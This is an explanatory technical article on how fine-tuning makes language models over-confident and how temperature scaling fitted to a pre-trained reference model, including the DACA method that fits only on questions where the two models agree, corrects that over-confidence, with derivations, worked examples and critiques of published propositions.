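# Distilling output confidence from a reference model into a fine-tuned model

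## Confidence, calibration and what fine-tuning does to them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pre-train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it (papers also say post-train) into an assistant, using example replies to instructions, people's preferences between pairs of replies, or rewards for correct answers. The fine-tuned model usually answers questions more accurately than the pre-trained one, but its probabilities become less trustworthy. For example, it may assign 95% to answers that are right far less often than that. The pre-trained model's probabilities are often closer to its real success rate, so since 2023 researchers have been using them as a reference to correct the fine-tuned model's probabilities.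 This correction doesn't require questions with known answers.

People and programs can act on a model's probabilities if they are trustworthy. A hospital could let a model's answer through when the probability is high and send the question to a doctor when it is low. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, had a model look up documents for trivia questions only when it was unsure, and 58% of the look-ups were enough for 95% of the achievable gain in accuracy. Such rules don't work if the model gives every answer a probability of 95%.

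### From logits to confidence

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest place to read a model's probabilities. The prompt contains the question and the options, lettered A to D, and breaks off where the answer should come. At that point the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. One keeps the logits of the four letters, z = (z_A, z_B, z_C, z_D), and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

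qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 83%, 11%, 4% and 1.5%. The model's answer is the most probable option, A, and its confidence is that option's probability, 83%.

Restricting the softmax to the four letters matters because a pre-trained model continues text, and the natural continuation of an exam question need not start with a letter. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) found that pre-trained Llama models put little total probability on the letters when the prompt held no worked examples, so their raw confidence was too low. Five worked examples largely fixed this. The paper therefore separates uncertainty about the format of the reply from uncertainty about the answer. Dividing by the letters' total, as the softmax above does, removes the probability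 that went to other ways of starting the reply.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is well calibrated when 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and so on, so that Pr(answer right | confidence = c) = c for every confidence level c. Calibration is a property of a model on a set of questions, since a single answer can only be right or wrong.

To check calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, a well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an over-confident model's lie below it. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4's average confidence was 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 at a similar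 confidence was right 55% of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence, each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions, sorted for brevity into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
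|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 10 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 (60%) | 10 | 3 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 96% | 39 (78%) | 18 | 9 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 12 percentage points. This equals mean confidence (79%) minus accuracy (67%) because no bin is under-confident. If some bins were over-confident and others under-confident, the ECE would be larger than that difference.

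Most papers use ten bins but set the boundaries differently. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each. ECEs from different papers would therefore be only roughly comparable even if the prompts and test questions were the same.

ECE also does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration*. A model that gave 60% confidence to every answer and was right 60% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the errors. Measuring this separation requires another metric, such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

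### Temperature

The simplest way to correct an over-confident model is to divide all its logits by one positive number, the temperature τ, before the softmax:

q(τ) = softmax(z / τ)

With τ = 2, the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in A drops from 83% to 58%. As τ grows without limit, the confidence falls towards 1/K, where K is the number of options, so with four options it approaches 25%. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. The order of the logits never changes, so A remains the answer at every temperature and the correction cannot reduce accuracy.

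Labelled temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger described in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), fits τ on questions whose right answers are known. The fitted τ minimizes the average of −log q_y(τ) over these questions, where y is the right option. This loss is very large when the model assigns almost no probability to the right option, so a model that is often confidently wrong ends up with a τ above 1.

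Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* that labelled temperature scaling reduced ECE from 10.8 to 1.5 points for a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7 to 2.3 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B. Softening all predictions with a single temperature therefore removed much of the over-confidence, at least in these two models.

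### KL divergence and its direction

To copy confidence from one model to another, one needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the reference model's distribution over the options and q for the fine-tuned model's,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Suppose there are two options, and the reference model p gives them 70% and 30% while the fine-tuned model q gives them 95% and 5%. Then KL(p ‖ q) is 0.32 (in natural logarithms) and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.20. If q moved further towards 100% and 0%, KL(p ‖ q) would grow without bound, because p still gives 30% to an option whose probability under q is approaching zero. KL(q ‖ p) would never exceed 0.36. The methods for borrowing confidence use KL(p ‖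 q), which penalises over-confidence heavily.

Borrowing confidence from a reference model is closely related to temperature scaling with labels. If p puts all its weight on the correct option y, KL(p ‖ q) reduces to −log q_y, which is the loss on labelled questions. Borrowing replaces the known answer with the reference model's probabilities, which are spread across the options.

### The evidence that fine-tuning raises confidence too far

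In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with pre-trained models but also tested one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's past judgements to teach a model to produce replies they would probably prefer. This model looked very badly calibrated. Using a temperature of 2.5 for all tests largely fixed the problem, but they warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct.

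OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report made the effect widely known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, which *SupportCal* summarizes as showing more over-confidence despite better task performance. He and colleagues compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their fine-tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. Every fine-tuned model had a higher ECE than its pre-trained counterpart. Worked examples in the prompt helped the pre-trained models a lot but made little difference to the fine-tuned ones.

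Which stage of fine-tuning does the harm? Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, could look at this directly, because the research institute Ai2 had published its Tülu 3 model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, as it stood after each stage. They tested the three versions on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams:

- After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example replies, the ECE was 14.9 points.
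- With direct preference optimization (DPO) added, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, it was 25.1.
- With reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) on top, where a program checks the answer and pays out the reward, it was 25.2.

Preference training added ten points. The last stage added less than a tenth of a point, well within the variation between repeated runs. Luo and colleagues give no figure for Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning, so how much harm the supervised stage did has to be inferred from the figures for other pre-trained models on the same questions, which are 9.5 for Llama-3-8B, 7.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.4 for Gemma-3-12B.

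Reinforcement learning can worsen calibration, even though Tülu's calibration changed little in its last step. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through training with GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of reinforcement learning, and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and the paper's measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Tülu's calibration may have had little room left to worsen after DPO, or its last stage may have been too mild to have much effect.

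The recent paper *SupportCal* reports very large uncorrected ECEs for fine-tuned models on MedMCQA, including 20.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 23.1 for Llama-3-8B. Within the Gemma 3 family, ECE falls with model size, from 50.4 at 4 billion parameters to 38.0 at 12 billion and 30.1 at 27 billion.

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used 22,267 factual questions that the models answered in their own words, and measured confidence as the geometric mean probability of the tokens in each answer.

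| Model | Accuracy, pre-trained (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | ECE, pre-trained (points) | ECE, fine-tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 | 41.6 | 9.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 | 37.9 | 4.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 45.6 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 | 47.6 | 1.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 | 43.4 | 6.6 | 37.1 |

The fine-tuned models were less accurate here, which is unusual, and lower accuracy creates a gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. That could explain about ten of the 24 points by which ECE rose for Llama-3.1-8B. The other 15 or so must come from higher confidence.

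Huang and colleagues also counted wrong answers given at 95% confidence or more, and found 10 to 35 times as many after fine-tuning. Those multiples are rough, since two of the paper's tables give different counts (1,768 such errors for the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in one, 924 in the other). They also asked the fine-tuned models the same questions without the chat formatting they normally receive. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 63 and 18 for the pre-trained versions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the over-confidence, but their counts make this less clear, since the formatting accounts for about half of the added errors in Mistral and about 85% in LLaMA. The formatting does not explain the whole increase, because even without it the fine-tuned models made at least four times as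 many confident errors as the pre-trained ones.

### Why pre-training rewards honest probabilities

Pre-training minimises −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time, and that the model gives it a probability c and the only alternative 1 − c. The average loss is

−0.6 log c − 0.4 log(1 − c)

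which is smallest at c = 0.6. At c = 0.7 the loss is 0.696 instead of 0.673, and at c = 0.99 it is 1.85. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper: the model does best by stating the true frequency. Xie and colleagues put the same thing in terms of KL divergence, since minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the distribution of the data to that of the model.

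This does not yet show that a real network, which never reaches the lowest possible loss, will be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no simple rule for adjusting its confidence, such as "wherever it is 70%, lower it to 60%", would reduce the loss. They then assume that pre-training continues until no such rule would help. The assumption is plausible, but they can prove only weaker versions of it. It also requires that the model can predict, before it starts to reply, how likely it is to give each answer. The model cannot do this when it has to reason its way to the answer, and pre-trained models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were indeed badly calibrated. In more than 650 experiments on open questions, nearly all the pre-trained models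 that answered directly were well calibrated, while many fine-tuned ones were over-confident.

### Why rewards and preferences do not

Under reinforcement learning, a slight edge for one answer is enough to push its probability all the way up. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, on questions where the first option is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model picks the first option with probability c, its expected reward is 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c), or 0.4 + 0.2c. This increases linearly with c, so the best policy is c = 1. Xie and colleagues describe the same process in PPO and GRPO, where each round of training shifts more probability onto whatever has done slightly better than average.

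Reinforcement learning can favour replies with modest confidence only if the model produces some. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) looked for such replies by drawing 64 samples per question from the model before training and checking how often the final answer had a probability above 99%. The samples showed no useful spread of confidence levels, so the training had no better-calibrated replies to reinforce.

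For each of the two replies, DPO divides the reply's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the starting model. The loss depends only on how far the preferred reply's ratio exceeds the rejected one's, and for any given pair it keeps falling as that gap widens. It does not depend on the absolute probability of either reply or on how often such a reply is right.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same proper loss as pre-training, so on this theory it should do little harm to calibration. The evidence partly supports this. When He and colleagues tracked Mistral-7B through its training into the assistant Zephyr, its confidence held steady during SFT and then jumped with DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in Zephyr models on open questions. Xie and colleagues even used SFT to repair calibration. They took a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, whose last training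 stage had been reinforcement learning, and trained it further on correct answers, which cut its average ECE over seven tasks from 16.3 to 3.4 points.

But a proper loss encourages calibrated probabilities only on the kind of data the model trains on. In a study by He and colleagues, a Llama-1 model grew more confident both during SFT and afterwards. They then trained this model on a toy task, picking a named English word from four options, and tested it on MMLU, an unrelated exam in 57 subjects. When they trained it only on the opening bracket of the reply, "(", its calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the pre-trained model given worked examples. When they trained it on the choice of letter, it became over-confident on MMLU too, most of all with DPO.

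### Few labels, but a reference at hand

Temperature scaling with labelled data would fix much of this if labels were always available. In medicine or advanced mathematics, experts have to write them, and each new task needs its own labels because the best temperature varies between tasks. A handful of labels per task is not enough. When He et al. fitted a temperature for Llama-2-Chat 70B using five labelled examples per task, the model was worse calibrated on some tasks than it was with no correction. With only five examples, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and which of these values results depends on chance.

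Unlabelled questions accumulate whenever people use a model, and the pre-trained versions of many openly published models can be downloaded. Getting a pre-trained model's probabilities on those questions takes one extra run and no expert's time. He et al. (2023) fitted the temperature to the pre-trained model's distribution instead of to the right answers. On the same five examples per task, this was the only method they tested that improved on the uncorrected model in every case. It relies on the pre-trained model being well calibrated on the task, and they note that not every pre-trained model is.

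## Matching the reference on every question

The simplest way to borrow confidence keeps temperature scaling as it is and replaces the labels with the reference's probabilities. Both models answer the same N unlabelled questions. The fitted temperature is the one that brings the fine-tuned model's softened distributions closest, on average, to the reference's:

L(τ) = (1/N) Σₙ KL(pₙ ‖ softmax(zₙ / τ))

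Here pₙ is the reference's distribution over the options of question n, and zₙ is the vector of the fine-tuned model's logits for the same options. The label-free fit that He and colleagues used for Llama-2-Chat was essentially this method. Luo and colleagues call it "naive confidence alignment". Their 2025 paper introduced a repaired version, DACA (Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment). They found that the naive method can make an over-confident model under-confident. The cause is disagreement questions, on which the two models choose different answers.

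### What the fitted temperature balances

The algebra is easier with β = 1/τ. The uncorrected model has β = 1, and β = 0 stands for an infinitely high temperature, at which all options are equally probable. Write q(β) for softmax(βz). Since log qᵢ(β) = βzᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ), the KL divergence on one question is

ℓ(β) = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − β Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ

The first term does not depend on β. The derivative of the second is Σᵢ qᵢ(β)zᵢ, and that of the third is −Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, so

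ℓ′(β) = Σᵢ qᵢ(β)zᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ

Both sums are expected values of the fine-tuned model's logits. The first is over answers drawn from the fine-tuned model's own softened distribution, and the second is over answers drawn from the reference's distribution. An over-confident model puts nearly all its probability on the option with the highest logit, so the first sum is larger and the fit lowers β, which softens the distribution. The best β makes the two sums equal.

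With many questions, the fit sets the average of the derivatives to zero. The expected logits then match on average over the whole set, though they may differ on every question. A question on which the reference assigns low probability to the fine-tuned model's answer can therefore lower the confidence on all the others.

The second derivative is the variance of the logits under q(β). It is positive unless all the logits are equal, so the curve L has a single lowest point and no other minimum where the fit could get stuck. *SupportCal* gives this derivation in its appendix, for a version of the objective that can weight questions differently. So if the method goes wrong, the cause is the objective it minimises, not the search for the minimum.

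### A worked example

Suppose the fine-tuned model's logits for four options are (4, 0, 0, 0). Its answer is A, with a confidence of 94.8%. The reference also chooses A but gives the options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The expected logit under the reference is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Under the softened distribution it is 4 times the probability of A, so the two are equal when that probability is 70%. This requires

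exp(4β) / (exp(4β) + 3) = 0.7

which gives exp(4β) = 7, β = 0.486 and τ = 2.06. The temperature has done what was wanted, and the fine-tuned model now gives its answer the same 70% as the reference.

Now let the reference choose B, with probabilities of 10%, 70%, 10% and 10%. The expected logit under the reference drops to 0.4. To match it, the fine-tuned model would have to give A a probability of 10%, but temperature cannot push the top option below 25%. Even at β = 0 the model's expected logit is 1, so the derivative is positive everywhere and every increase in τ lowers the divergence. The best temperature is therefore infinite, which reduces the confidence to 25%. Temperature cannot change the fine-tuned model's answer from A to B, so the closest it can get to the reference is to give all four options equal probability.

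In practice both sorts of question share one temperature. Take three questions on which the reference chooses A and one on which it chooses B, all with the same logits as before. The reference's average probability for A is (3 × 70% + 10%) / 4 = 55%, so the fit gives τ = 3.08 and a confidence of 55% on all four. The three agreement questions end up 15 points below the reference's own confidence because of a single disagreement. Larger shares of disagreement do more damage:

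| Share of disagreement questions | Fitted temperature | Confidence on every question |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.06 | 70% |
| 25% | 3.08 | 55% |
| 50% | 5.77 | 40% |
| 75% | infinite | 25% |

Shares of 25% to 50% are realistic. Among the models that *SupportCal* examines, fine-tuned models disagreed with their pre-trained versions on a median of 28.9% of the medical questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% of the math word problems in MathQA. In the example, those rates would give confidences of about 53% and 42%.

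A question's effect on the fitted temperature also depends on how far apart its logits are. Suppose that the logits on the one disagreement question in four are (8, 0, 0, 0), so that its uncorrected confidence is 99.9% instead of 94.8%. The fitted temperature then rises from 3.08 to about 6. Confidence falls to 39% on the three agreement questions but only to 56% on the disagreement question, so it is now highest for the answer that the reference contradicts. Real sets of questions mix small and large logits, so the share of disagreements alone does not determine how much they raise the temperature.

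### When the best temperature is infinite

A finite optimum exists only if the curve L slopes downwards at β = 0, because it is convex and can't turn down later. At β = 0 the softened distribution is uniform, and the expected logit under it is the plain mean of the logits, z̄ = (1/K) Σᵢ zᵢ. The slope there is therefore −m, where

m = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − z̄

for a single question. For a set of questions, one averages m over the set. *SupportCal* states the result as its Proposition 1: the best temperature is finite, and unique, exactly when this average is positive. (The proposition averages with weights, which are all equal in the simple method.) The mean logit under the reference's probabilities must exceed the plain mean.

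In the other half of the proof, as β grows very large, the softened distribution concentrates on the top option, and the slope approaches the highest logit minus the expected logit under p. This is positive because the reference gives every option some probability. If the slope is negative at β = 0, it must cross zero, and convexity allows only one crossing. If it starts at zero or above, it only grows, and L is lowest at β = 0.

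The quantity m is also K times the covariance, across the options, between the reference's probabilities and the fine-tuned model's logits. So the temperature stays finite when, on balance, the fine-tuned model gives higher logits to the options that the reference gives higher probabilities. This depends on all the options, not only the two models' top choices.

### A proposition that holds for two options but not for more

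Before *SupportCal* appeared, Luo and colleagues had offered a simpler condition. According to their Proposition 3.3, the best temperature for a single question is infinite if the reference gives the fine-tuned model's answer a probability below 1/K.

With two options this is right. If the other option is o, the margin works out as

m = (p_c − ½)(z_c − z_o)

The second factor is positive because c is the fine-tuned model's answer, so m is negative whenever p_c is below one half. A similar condition holds for any number of options if all the losing options have the same logit. In the example with (4, 0, 0, 0), m = 4(p_A − ¼), so m is negative whenever p_A is below one quarter.

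With three or more options and unequal logits it can fail. Take z = (5, 4.9, 0, 0) and p = (0.2, 0.78, 0.01, 0.01). The fine-tuned model chooses A by a hair. The reference gives A only 20%, which is below 1/4, so the proposition predicts an infinite temperature. But the expected logit under the reference is

0.2 × 5 + 0.78 × 4.9 = 4.82

and the plain mean is 2.48. The margin is well above zero, and the best temperature is about 1.37. At that temperature the confidence in A is 50.5%, hardly lower than the 52.1% before correction.

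The two models assign different probabilities to A and B, but both give C and D very little. An infinite temperature would raise the combined probability of C and D to 50%, compared with 2% in the reference. The KL divergence is 0.222 without correction, 0.206 at the best temperature and 0.779 at an infinite temperature.

In their proof, Luo and colleagues show that the cross-entropy (the part of the KL divergence that depends on τ) grows without bound as τ approaches zero and approaches log K as τ goes to infinity. They then incorrectly assume that it always decreases in between. In the counterexample, it falls to 0.81 and then rises back toward log 4 (about 1.39).

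The condition can also fail in the other direction. With the same logits, (5, 4.9, 0, 0), suppose the reference's probabilities are 34%, 2%, 32% and 32%. Both models choose A, and the reference gives it more than 1/4. But the expected logit under the reference is 1.80, below the mean logit of 2.48, so the best temperature is infinite.

Some disagreements call for a finite temperature. If the logits are (4, 0, 0, 0) and the reference gives A 35% and B 45%, the models disagree, but the best temperature is 8.3. *SupportCal* found disagreement questions with positive and with negative m on MedMCQA, MathQA and a tweet sentiment task. A question with positive m can still do harm, because it raises the shared temperature whenever its own best temperature is higher. The question above would raise the temperature of a set that otherwise needed about 2.

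Proposition 3.3 is therefore too strong as a general claim about disagreement, but its practical message largely holds. When the reference gives little probability to the fine-tuned model's answer and the remaining options have similar logits, fitting that question alone raises the temperature without limit. In a set of questions, those where the models agree usually keep the temperature finite, but it is still higher than those questions would need on their own.

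### Why the copied confidence is too low

None of this shows that the higher temperature is wrong. The objective contains no labels, so disagreements raise the temperature in the same way whether the fine-tuned model is right or wrong. If it were usually wrong when it disagreed with the reference model, low confidence would be appropriate. The case against the method also needs a claim about accuracy, which Luo and colleagues make in Proposition 3.2.

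They model the unlabelled questions as a mixture, with a share π of disagreement questions and a share 1 − π of agreement questions. Robust statistics uses the same form to describe clean data contaminated by a few bad observations. They then ask what calibration error remains in the best case, where the reference is perfectly calibrated and the fine-tuned model copies its confidence perfectly.

Suppose the models agree on 75% of the questions and are right on 75% of those. On the other 25%, the reference is right 15% of the time and the fine-tuned model 55% of the time. (Both are wrong on the remaining 30% of the disagreements, since two different answers cannot both be right.) Then

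- reference accuracy = 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 15% = 60%
- fine-tuned accuracy = 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 55% = 70%

A perfectly calibrated reference with an accuracy of 60% has an average confidence of 60%. The fine-tuned model copies that average but is right 70% of the time, so it is under-confident by ten percentage points. This happens because the reference's confidence estimates how often its own answers are right, but the fine-tuned model gives a different, usually better, answer on a quarter of the questions.

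On agreement questions the two models are right or wrong together, so only disagreements contribute to the gap:

gap = π · |accuracy of the reference on disagreements − accuracy of the fine-tuned model on disagreements|

Here that is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. The printed proposition multiplies by π but averages the difference over all unlabelled questions instead of only the disagreements. This counts the share of disagreements twice and would give 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points. It looks like a mistake. Either the average should be over only the disagreements, or the factor π should be removed.

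This gap is also called the ECE in the proposition, but in general it is only a lower bound on the ECE. The proof in the paper's appendix averages signed differences, so over-confidence in one bin can cancel under-confidence in another, which cannot happen in the ECE.

Suppose that in this example the reference uses only two levels of confidence, 80% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. The two models agree on every question in the first half. In the second half, they agree on half of the questions, where both are right 65% of the time, and disagree on the rest.

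| Copied confidence | Share of questions | Reference right | Fine-tuned model right | Gap for the fine-tuned model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 20 |

The reference's ECE is zero, the fine-tuned model's is 10 points, and the bound holds with equality. Suppose instead that some of the disagreements fall in the upper half, and the fine-tuned model does worse than the reference on them. Its accuracy might then be 77% in the upper half and 63% in the lower. Overall accuracy is still 70% and still differs from average confidence by 10 points, but the ECE is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 23 = 13 points.

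The KL objective does worse than this ideal, because it does not copy confidence in the sense of Proposition 3.2. That proposition gives the fine-tuned model the reference's confidence in the reference's answer. The KL divergence compares the distributions option by option, so what matters on a disagreement is the reference's probability for the fine-tuned model's answer, which is lower still. In the example, let this be 20%, with 40% on the reference's own choice. If all the logits have the form (4, 0, 0, 0), with the 4 on whichever option the fine-tuned model chooses, the fitted confidence is the reference's average probability for the fine-tuned model's answers:

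0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 55%

The method gives τ = 3.08, which leaves the model 15 points under-confident. Temperature scaling with labels would give τ = 2.06 and a confidence of 70%, which equals the true accuracy. Without any correction, the model would be almost 25 points over-confident.

The last comparison may explain why He and colleagues found that fitting to the pre-trained model helped in every case they tried, while Luo and colleagues treat the same idea as a failure. Fitting can make a badly over-confident model too cautious and still lower its ECE. But the excess caution is a problem in use, because a hospital that accepts only answers with at least 60% confidence would send every question in this example to a doctor, even though the model is right on 70% of them.

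The argument depends on fine-tuning having improved the answers. In the abstract of the published paper, Luo and colleagues say that when the two models disagree, the reference's confidence underestimates the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which causes a larger τ and makes the predictions under-confident. More exactly, the reference's low probability for the fine-tuned model's answer causes the larger τ, and the fine-tuned model's higher accuracy makes that τ too large.

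Where fine-tuning lowers accuracy, copying the reference's confidence makes the fine-tuned model over-confident rather than under-confident. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost nearly ten points of accuracy on the open factual questions of Huang and colleagues, so perfectly copying a calibrated reference's confidence would leave it over-confident by the same amount. If the two models were equally accurate on the questions they answer differently, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be zero, although the ECE might not be.

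### The demonstration on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat

Luo and colleagues show the effect in a real model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, on two of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam: computer security and college chemistry. After they fitted its temperature to the pre-trained model on every question, its accuracy was well above its confidence in the reliability diagram. Without correction, the model is heavily over-confident, with an average ECE of 22.0 points across all subjects, so the fit overcorrected.

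They then fitted the temperature on the disagreement questions alone, on the agreement questions alone and on both together, and plotted it as training went on. On the disagreements it kept climbing to a very high value. The agreements alone gave a lower temperature than the full set did. This is the pattern that the derivative predicts, if most of the disagreements have a negative m. (The paper describes the gradient with respect to τ as positive on disagreements. It is the gradient in β that is positive. The gradient in τ is negative, which is why gradient descent raises τ.)

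If the best temperature on the disagreements is infinite, the height of that curve depends mainly on when training stops. Luo and colleagues trained for 400 passes over the questions with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.05. Each Adam update typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate. Their batches hold 256 questions, probably more than the validation set of any one subject, so each pass would be a single update and τ could rise by about 20 at most. At τ = 21, logits of (4, 0, 0, 0) already give a confidence of 29%, close to the 25% that an infinite temperature would give.

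The demonstration is better evidence for the explanation than for the size of the harm. It covers two subjects, and the paper plots the results without giving an ECE for the naive method. The tables that compare methods on MMLU, MathQA and MedMCQA also omit the naive method. Further reliability diagrams in the appendix show under-confidence in models other than Yi.

Later papers accept this diagnosis but differ on how much follows from it. Luo and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on dual alignment, attribute the under-confidence to fitting on disagreements and credit DACA with avoiding it by leaving those disagreements out. In *SupportCal*, however, putting some of the disagreements back into the fit lowered ECE. It was lowest with about half of them back and rose again as the rest were added.

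## Matching only where the two models agree

DACA, which Luo and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, leaves the disagreement questions out of the fit:

1. Run the reference and the fine-tuned model on the same unlabelled questions and store both models' logits for the options.
2. Keep the questions on which the two models choose the same option and discard the others.
3. Find the temperature that brings the fine-tuned model's distributions closest to the reference's on the questions that remain.
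4. Divide the fine-tuned model's logits by this temperature on every future question.

The reference model is needed only to fit the temperature. Without running it on a new question, there is no way to tell whether the two models agree, so the temperature applies to every new question.

Let aₙ be 1 if both models choose the same answer to question n and 0 if they don't. The loss is then

L(τ) = (1/N) Σₙ aₙ KL(pₙ ‖ softmax(zₙ / τ))

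The values aₙ stay fixed during the fit because temperature never changes the fine-tuned model's answer. The loss is therefore still convex in β, and the best temperature makes the two expected logits equal over the agreement questions alone. Restricting the fit to these questions removes most of those that could push the temperature towards infinity.

In the earlier example with logits of (4, 0, 0, 0), fitting one temperature to all four questions gave τ = 3.08 and a confidence of 55%. DACA fits the temperature only to the three questions where the models agree, which gives τ = 2.06 and a confidence of 70%, the same as the reference's confidence on those three. The fourth question also gets 70%, although the reference chose a different answer there.

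### Vector and matrix scaling

Luo and colleagues also apply the filter to two more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each option its own multiplier and offset, so option i's logit becomes wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ. Matrix scaling computes Wz + b, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones. With four options, these corrections have 8 and 20 parameters, compared with one for temperature. The loss has the same form, but the softmax of the new logits replaces softmax(z / τ).

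Unlike temperature, both corrections can change the model's answer. As Luo and colleagues write it, the general loss includes only questions on which the two models agree after rescaling, so a question drops out if the correction moves the model's answer away from the reference's. In principle, a fit could lower its loss by creating disagreements. Gradient descent would not steer the fit toward them, because aₙ changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, but fixing the agreement set before fitting would be safer.

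On MedMCQA, the extra parameters in vector and matrix scaling brought no visible benefit over a single temperature. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, ECE fell from about 19 or 20 points to 3.8 with vector scaling, 3.7 with matrix scaling and 3.5 with a single temperature. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the results were 4.1, 4.4 and 3.9, in the same order. The differences between methods are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

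### Results on multiple-choice questions

For MMLU, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects on that subject's validation questions. They repeated the experiment with five wordings of the prompt, each consisting of an instruction, the question and the options, without worked examples. For MedMCQA and MathQA they fitted one temperature per model on 30% of the questions, tested on the other 70%, and averaged over five random splits. Some of the results are:

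| Questions | Fine-tuned model | ECE, uncorrected (points) | ECE with DACA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.7 | 8.6 |
| MMLU | Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.4 |
| MMLU | Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.2 | 9.5 |
| MMLU | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.9 | 7.8 |
| MedMCQA | DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 26.6 | 1.7 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 21.8 | 3.9 |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 19.8 | 3.5 |
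| MathQA | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32.8 | 2.8 |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 22.2 | 3.7 |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.2 | 7.5 |

The improvement of "up to 15.08%" in the paper's abstract is the drop for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU, in percentage points.

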